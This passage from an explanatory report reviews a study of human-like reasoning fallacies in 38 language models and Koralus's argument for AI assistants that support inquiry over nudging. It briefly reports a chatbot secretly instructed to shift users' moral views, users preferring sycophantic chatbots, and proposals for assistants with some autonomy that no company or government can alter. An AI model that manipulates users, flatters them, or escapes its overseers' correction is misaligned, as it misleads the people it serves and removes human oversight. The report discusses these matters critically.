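The team asked 38 models what followed from the premises and told them that the answer might be nothing. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, translated the answers into PyETR's notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether each answer followed logically and whether ETR predicted that people would accept it. A wrong answer that ETR predicted counted as a human-like fallacy.

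The team measured the models' capability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In models with higher ratings, a larger share of the wrong answers tended to be fallacies predicted by ETR (rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). This share also rose with average scores on a set of standard benchmarks and with the estimated computing power used in training.

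On average, the models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Correctness had practically no correlation with Arena rating (r = 0.004). The team also found no significant relationship between rating and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies. Human-like errors did make up a larger share of the mistakes of higher-rated models. The paper's title refers to this share, and is easy to misread as a claim about the total number of such errors.

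Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which reduces the card mistake in people. The reversal turned 20% to 88% of the fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. The effect looks much larger than in people, although the problems and measures were different.

Part of the improvement may not be due to order. In the team's published example, the reversed problem also changed the setting from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms. Some fallacies might also have disappeared if the team had asked the same question again. The reported statistics appear to count the fallacies that disappeared but not any new ones that the reversal caused. Order can matter for other reasons too. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes logic problems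 on which shuffling the statements changed models' accuracy. On one type of problem, shuffling helped by separating related statements that had formed a misleading pattern.

### How far the results support the hypothesis

The team chose problems on which ETR predicts a fallacy, so the low scores don't show how well models reason in general. The set also tested only half of Koralus's hypothesis that good and bad reasoning develop together, because it had no problems on which ETR predicts the right answer. ETR61 had both kinds of problem, and GPT-4 gave the predicted answer more often than GPT-3 across the whole set.

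Richardson and colleagues report no human answers to the 383 problems, so "human-like" here means "predicted by ETR". Equating the two is reasonable for the card mistake, which people make reliably, but less clearly justified for a problem with five premises, including the tautology that an imaginary element is or is not radioactive.

A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The 38 models are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they came from a few companies, and models from one company often share data and training methods. The authors do not claim to know the cause, but they suggest that stronger models may have trained on more fallacious human reasoning, or that training on human feedback may have made models reason more alike.

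A simpler explanation is that stronger models make fewer careless errors, so tempting errors make up a larger share of those that remain. This would also fit the 2023 results. ETR would still be of some use in identifying the tempting errors, but models need not have learned to reason as people do.

The instructions may have encouraged mistakes as well. The sample prompts required models to answer immediately and begin with "From the premises, we can conclude that", which makes it awkward to say that nothing follows. The study did not include the other kind of question from 2023, in which models only had to judge a conclusion and fallacies had not significantly increased.

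Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could use at most 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to do so. Even so, one of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, seems to have avoided these fallacies almost completely. Its reported statistics are consistent with only two fallacies, one of which disappeared when the premises were reversed. At least some models could evidently solve these problems by 2025.

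### Comparisons with newer models

The team later presented the study at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, under the more cautious title *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2026). All the models it tested date from before May 2025, and newer models now outperform them. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the study or a rerun of either problem set on 2026 models.

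*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 50 language models, released up to April 2026, on 258 psychological experiments. Larger and newer models matched human judgments better, though still far from perfectly. But many of these experiments concerned questions with no right answer, such as who deserves blame for an accident.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used everyday questions that have a better answer. One question was whether a bowl of soup on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. People chose correctly 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. These two models matched the pattern of human answers less closely than some weaker ones. The closest match was a small model that was right 61% of the time.

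These findings are compatible. A model can become both more capable and more human-like on questions that have no right answer, but it has to differ from people to correctly answer questions they often get wrong. ETR's fallacies occur on such often-missed questions, so current models might well commit too few of them in a rerun for the fallacies' share of the errors to mean much.

Models and people may make the same mistake for different reasons. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for an explanation like ETR's. On versions of Wason's task about what people may or must do, models' errors suggested that they focused on the items named in the rule, which resembles the matching step in ETR. However, *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used context to interpret "if"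 sentences less consistently than people did. If people make the card mistake partly because they read more into the words than their literal meaning, models may be reaching the same wrong answer in a different way.

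## The argument for AI that supports inquiry instead of steering choices

People increasingly reason with the help of language models, and Koralus's main philosophical work on AI concerns what that help should be like. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025), a *Mind & Society* paper written with Cosmos funding, he argues that AI should help people think questions through instead of steering them towards choices that someone else considers good. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper, so any objection given here without a critic's name is this report's own.

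### The dilemma of agency and autonomy

Koralus uses "agency" to mean the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, and "autonomy" to mean self-rule, or ownership of one's judgments. People already face more choices than they can consider properly, and AI will add to them. Those who refuse its help may fall behind those who accept it, and may stop believing that they can achieve much. But those who accept it may come to live by priorities that aren't theirs, which Koralus, borrowing a phrase from McCord, calls "autocomplete for life".

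He returned to the dilemma in January 2026, in a lecture at Oxford's Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI. In the lecture, which the Institute for Ethics in AI has published, he said that people often get more from AI by giving it a high-level goal than by managing each step, and that letting it suggest alternatives seems obvious. People therefore have a constant incentive to hand over more of their thinking, and Koralus asked at what point a judgment stops being their own. Social media already shows this on a small scale, since people can spend half an hour watching cat videos without having intended to.

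One possible response to the dilemma is to ask AI to make people better off while leaving them free to choose. Koralus thinks governments have already tried a version of this, called nudging.

### Sunstein's defence of nudges

A nudge shifts behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. For example, more employees save for retirement if their employer enrols them in a pension plan and lets them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, argued in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) that it is pointless to object to nudges in general, because every choice has to be presented in some way. The employer can enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or make them decide before they can continue, which is itself slightly coercive. Sunstein also argued that concern for welfare, autonomy or dignity can make a nudge permissible or even obligatory.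 He ruled out manipulation and illicit aims, and said that officials owe citizens transparency.

Koralus replies that these conditions undermine the idea that nudging is a neutral technique. If officials must defend the aim and openness of each nudge, they can't justify one just by saying that it leaves every option available.

He also doubts that framing is as powerful as popular books suggest. Wording makes little difference to many choices, and some framing effects fade as people gain experience. He cites a 2022 analysis that corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, and found no evidence that nudges work.

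Koralus also objects to how broadly Sunstein uses the word "architecture". Sunstein counts even a steep hill or a romantic moon as part of the "architecture" of a choice. Koralus thinks one might as well call the uncharted Amazon "garden architecture" and conclude that garden architecture is inevitable. This usage hides the difference between circumstances that nobody designed and a default that a government team built to change behaviour. Sunstein also questions the distinction between acting and failing to act, but Koralus says a liberal government needs that distinction because it must leave people free to do many things that the government itself may not do.

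Most of this argument does not undermine the pension example, because the employer still has to pick one of the three arrangements and Koralus accepts that people lack the attention to consider every default. He has shown that nudges need as much justification as any other policy, but not that they are wrong.

His use of the evidence also creates a difficulty for him, because if nudges barely work, it is hard to see how AI could turn them into the "soft totalitarianism" he fears. He needs AI to be much more persuasive than a form or a label, and some evidence suggests it can be. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. Participants did not notice the intent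 and found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. However, the chatbot persuaded people through conversation rather than by rearranging their options.

### Learning without a central planner

Koralus's deeper objection to nudging comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper. Hayek argued that prices coordinate knowledge scattered among many people, and Popper argued that science advances through criticism and the correction of errors. In Koralus's terms, markets and science are both forms of "decentralized adaptive learning". Individuals try things, respond to what happens and learn from one another, without a central agency setting most prices or deciding scientific conclusions.

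He thinks this ability to adapt matters more than any result it has produced so far, because circumstances keep changing. A planner who asks only whether a default is good for people now will overlook how it affects their ability to cope later. Koralus returns to the example of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employers promised a fixed pension, so employees had little reason to learn financial planning, and many were unprepared when such pensions became rarer. Automatic enrolment in an index fund, which tracks the whole stock market, could leave people unprepared again. He raises the possibility, without predicting it, that privately owned AI companies will absorb much of the economy, leaving less for funds that hold only public companies.

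Pensions are an awkward example, however. People learn from trial and error when they get quick feedback and another chance. Someone who saves too little finds out decades later, when it is too late to try again. The argument is stronger for choices that people make often, such as what to eat or read.

### Personalized nudges and public scrutiny

A default that helps the average person may harm others. Koralus cites research in which warning labels for sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who did not need the labels and disliked them. Sunstein's remedy is personalization. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024), he proposed AI systems to help consumers whose biases or lack of information lead them to make choices that harm them later. He wanted people to keep a great deal of freedom to choose, and warned that self-interested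 companies might use the same systems to exploit them.

Koralus asks whom such a system would serve. He notes that a health agency might confront someone with a gruesome warning, but asks who would buy an assistant that did the same. He infers that many personalized nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the AI. He draws this conclusion a little too quickly, since people do pay for help in resisting temptation, and a smoker who wants to quit might welcome the warning.

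His argument about scrutiny is better. Everyone can see a printed label and complain about it, but if an AI system nudges each person differently, people have no shared experience to discuss. A general notice that the system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help them about as much as a cookie banner does, so personalized nudges would fail Sunstein's test of transparency. Koralus also worries that if a single system shapes many decisions, people will rarely encounter the options it wrongly rules out, and that companies will learn to exploit its criteria, as they already do by tailoring websites to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

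Personalization makes scrutiny harder, but a regulator could still test a system with thousands of invented users and publish the results. The assistants Koralus wants would pose the same problem, because they would be highly personalized and even more private. If one of them quietly favoured certain conclusions, its users would have just as little shared experience to help them detect it. He has to rely on users' control over their assistants to prevent this.

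Sunstein has continued to defend choice engines. In *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) he argued that engines that the law authorizes or requires could raise welfare while preserving autonomy, and in *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) he appealed to Mill and Hayek while calling for legal safeguards against manipulation. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* contains the related defence that AI could make nudges more respectful by identifying what each person wants and helping them get it.

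McCord answered *Liberal AI* in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, using the same distinction between agency and autonomy as Koralus. A choice engine would steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and McCord argues that in practice the engine will. McCord also reads Mill as saying that people develop judgment by exercising it, so even excellent advice could weaken it over time. This supports Koralus's argument, though it is hardly independent of it. Mill's point also raises a problem for Koralus's own proposal, because he wants assistants to spare people mental effort.

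### Questions that leave a view one's own

Koralus contrasts two ways of changing someone's mind, rhetoric and philosophy. Rhetoric serves a practical purpose regardless of truth, and he regards social media recommendation systems as automated rhetoric. Philosophy seeks truth, and he thinks it is the only general model we have of changing someone's view while preserving their autonomy.

Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at a watch justifies a belief about the time. A friend then describes a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon, when it happens to show noon. The person's belief is true and justified, yet most people conclude that it isn't knowledge, and they are likely to give up the definition. According to Koralus, this change of view is their own, no matter who raised the question, because they answered it using their own judgment.

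He explains this through erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a judgment would survive further relevant questions. People seek this state "weakly", meaning they respond to questions that come up but don't look for every possible one, because doing so would paralyse them. A question that brings them closer to equilibrium serves an aim they already have.

Questions can also lead people away from the choice they would make on reflection. For example, someone in a hurry might open a delivery app to order their usual fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which they would also choose after careful thought. The app displays the question, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" Worried about missing out, the customer orders something else. The app has shown nothing false and removed no options, but the customer would not have made the new choice on reflection.

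Koralus concludes that helpful and manipulative questions differ in their aim. In the January lecture he said that no fixed sequence of questions would distinguish a philosopher from a sophist. If so, users can't tell from a conversation alone which one they are talking to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of people debating with chatbots, probing questions had a 45% success rate in shifting people's stances, compared with 50% for logical arguments. Questions can evidently accompany a change of mind about as often as arguments do, whether or not the new view is better.

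It might be more practical to judge an assistant by its effects. Researchers could ask its users further questions a week later and see whether they still held the same view, though someone would have to choose those questions.

### The inquiry complex and the good tutor

Koralus's answer is the "inquiry complex", a structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers expects any serious view on a subject to address. The community need not agree on the answers. Philosophers who disagree about almost everything can still agree that a paper is good, because they agree on which issues it had to address. An inquiry complex also excludes some questions. A biologist doesn't have to rule out the possibility that an evil demon is faking the data, and someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether there are even lovelier friends at another table.

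He wants an AI assistant to use these questions as a good philosophy tutor would, making sure students know the main views and questions and helping them reach a position that holds up. The tutor's own opinion influences which questions come up, but students may never learn what it is and are free to disagree with it. Tutor and student may each reach equilibrium with different views.

Koralus sees no threat to autonomy here, but his own theory gives some reason for concern. If people tend to settle on an answer before considering enough possibilities, whoever chooses the questions has considerable influence over the answer. In *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, a report on a discussion of the paper, Kim asked how questions could guide reflection without becoming "another form of gentle control".

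It is also unclear which communities count as truth-seekers. Philosophy journals and departments broadly share standards, but on a subject like vaccination, rival groups each have their own list of questions. Koralus would let users draw on the communities they wish to join, so a conspiracy theorist could reach a stable view by facing only the questions that suit the theory. Designers who excluded groups of conspiracy theorists would become the central authority Koralus wants to avoid. He accepts that nobody can permanently settle which questions are appropriate, and he relies on communities to keep revising them.

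HAI Lab has built a first prototype, Inquiry Chat. According to HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex*, the prototype uses a "shard", a part of an inquiry complex structured as a graph of questions, with background material for each question. An AI system takes the user through the questions by text or voice and tracks how well the user's judgment withstands them. The release includes two shards from Mill's *On Liberty* and instructions for building a handheld voice device. Because each shard comes from a source text, the prototype does not yet capture the changing consensus of a community. The lab has reported no results from users.

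### Eight design features

Koralus ends the paper with eight features that such an assistant would need.

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Seeking erotetic equilibrium | Helping users reach stable judgments with as little mental effort as possible |
| Individual inquiry complexes | Drawing questions from the communities that each user wants to join |
| Privacy | Protecting freedom of thought, so that users don't censor themselves while deliberating |
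| Security and trustworthiness | Resisting attackers who plant instructions or pose as someone else |
| Decentralized control and ownership | Stopping companies and governments from altering the assistant or cutting it off |
| Mutual educability | Learning from users and other AI systems, in ways that users authorize |
| A marketplace | Letting assistants and inquiry complexes compete |
| Modularity | Letting users add new technology without giving up control of the core |

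Modularity is meant to let users keep their thoughts private while using the most powerful models. Users might store their inquiry complexes themselves and send requests to an outside model in a form that doesn't reveal their thoughts. Koralus admits that this will be technically difficult. Even if it worked, the outside model would determine the wording and emphasis of each question, so users who owned the list of questions would control only part of the conversation.

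Control is also in tension with truth-seeking. Koralus argues that an assistant can't support someone's search for truth unless it seeks truth too, which requires some independence. In the lecture he asked, without settling the question, whether AI systems would therefore need "a significant degree of autonomy", and suggested that "maybe AI needs some autonomy to be able to keep ours". If users can adjust everything about an assistant, it may learn to avoid questions they don't welcome. An assistant that insists on asking such questions is not fully under the user's control.

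Some independence does seem to help. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used either a highly sycophantic chatbot, which tended to agree with them, or a less sycophantic one. Those who used the less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. People already accept a similar arrangement with human tutors, whom they can dismiss but can't tell what to think. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues similarly argue that people should be able to choose an AI system that holds them to their long-term goals, and they distinguish this "consented guidance" from goals that others impose. An assistant could then judge independently without being free to act as it likes, a distinction that Koralus's lecture did not draw.

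Koralus also said in the lecture that engineers now build AI without relying on logic, probability theory or cognitive science. This seems to conflict with HAI Lab's founding claim that human-centered tools must be based on an understanding of human intelligence. Both can be true if engineers can build a capable system without that understanding but need it to build one that reliably protects people's judgment.

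### Whether it would work, and whether people would want it

There is good evidence that ready-made advice can discourage independent judgment. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. When money depended on being right, people with advice still declined only 7% of the time. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument.

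It is less clear that questions do better. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students investigated climate change with an AI system that prompted their thinking. Their decision-making improved more than that of students who made the same inquiry without AI, and those who checked the AI's claims more often gained more. But no group received advice from AI instead, and the students who checked more may already have been more diligent. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) compared the two kinds of help for people writing mathematics problems. Revision took about twice as long with Socratic questions as with direct suggestions. Neither study tested whether people later judge better on their own after using an assistant that asks questions than after using one that gives advice, which is the comparison Koralus's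 argument most needs.

The extra time could also be a commercial problem. Koralus expects a marketplace to encourage better assistants, but customers may prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the votes. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

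Other studies suggest that demand depends on the task. Ten technically trained users in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) preferred an assistant that asked questions before diagnosing a problem, although it felt slower. Teachers in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) more often credited a Socratic chatbot with helping them learn, but it frustrated those who wanted a quick solution. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), which used a negotiation game, people who preferred an AI adviser or coach mostly cited better results, while those who wanted AI to negotiate for them said it was easier. A questioning assistant could probably find customers, but perhaps not among the people most inclined to hand over their judgment.

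### Free thought, decentralization and safety

Koralus made a more political version of the argument for a general audience in "Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?", an essay in *Reason* that he wrote with McCord and Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group. It appeared on 16 May 2025, about two months before the paper. The three writers fear that AI will become a "shadow censor" that hides dissenting ideas through ranking rules and default recommendations. They hope instead for AI that brings up counterarguments and prompts people to check the evidence.

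They base this on three principles from Mill, which they call "Mill's Trident": people make mistakes, opposing views improve ideas, and even true beliefs need regular questioning. In practice, they want more transparency, competition between AI systems, and freedom for users to move their data between them. Cosmos and Lukianoff's foundation announced $1 million in grants for open-source projects with these aims.

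One of their examples is a child with asthma who might benefit from an off-label treatment that an AI search omits because it lists only approved ones. The example also shows a risk of decentralization, since a system that shows more unapproved treatments will also show more useless and harmful ones. Private assistants that no central body can alter would also be harder to correct if faulty and harder to monitor if used to cause harm. Koralus acknowledges in a footnote to the paper that decentralization doesn't guarantee openness to new ideas or incentives to seek truth. Control may also remain concentrated because hardly anyone can afford the computing power to reproduce a leading model, as the *Reason* essay points out.

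Koralus appears to have said little in public about catastrophic risk from AI, and to have taken no public position on pausing or licensing its development. In the paper he writes that AI is too consequential to reject, and objects that discussions of its risks focus too much on centralization. The *Reason* essay criticises "safety-minded" decisions that restrict what people can see, but in a passage about content moderation, not catastrophe. The essay describes constitutional limits on government censorship as valuable and notes that they were not designed to oversee private AI systems, but it does not propose a law to do so. The paper sets aside the general question of how much the state should do. The Cosmos Institute's opposition to pausing AI and Kim's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposals for global surveillance are not evidence of Koralus's views.
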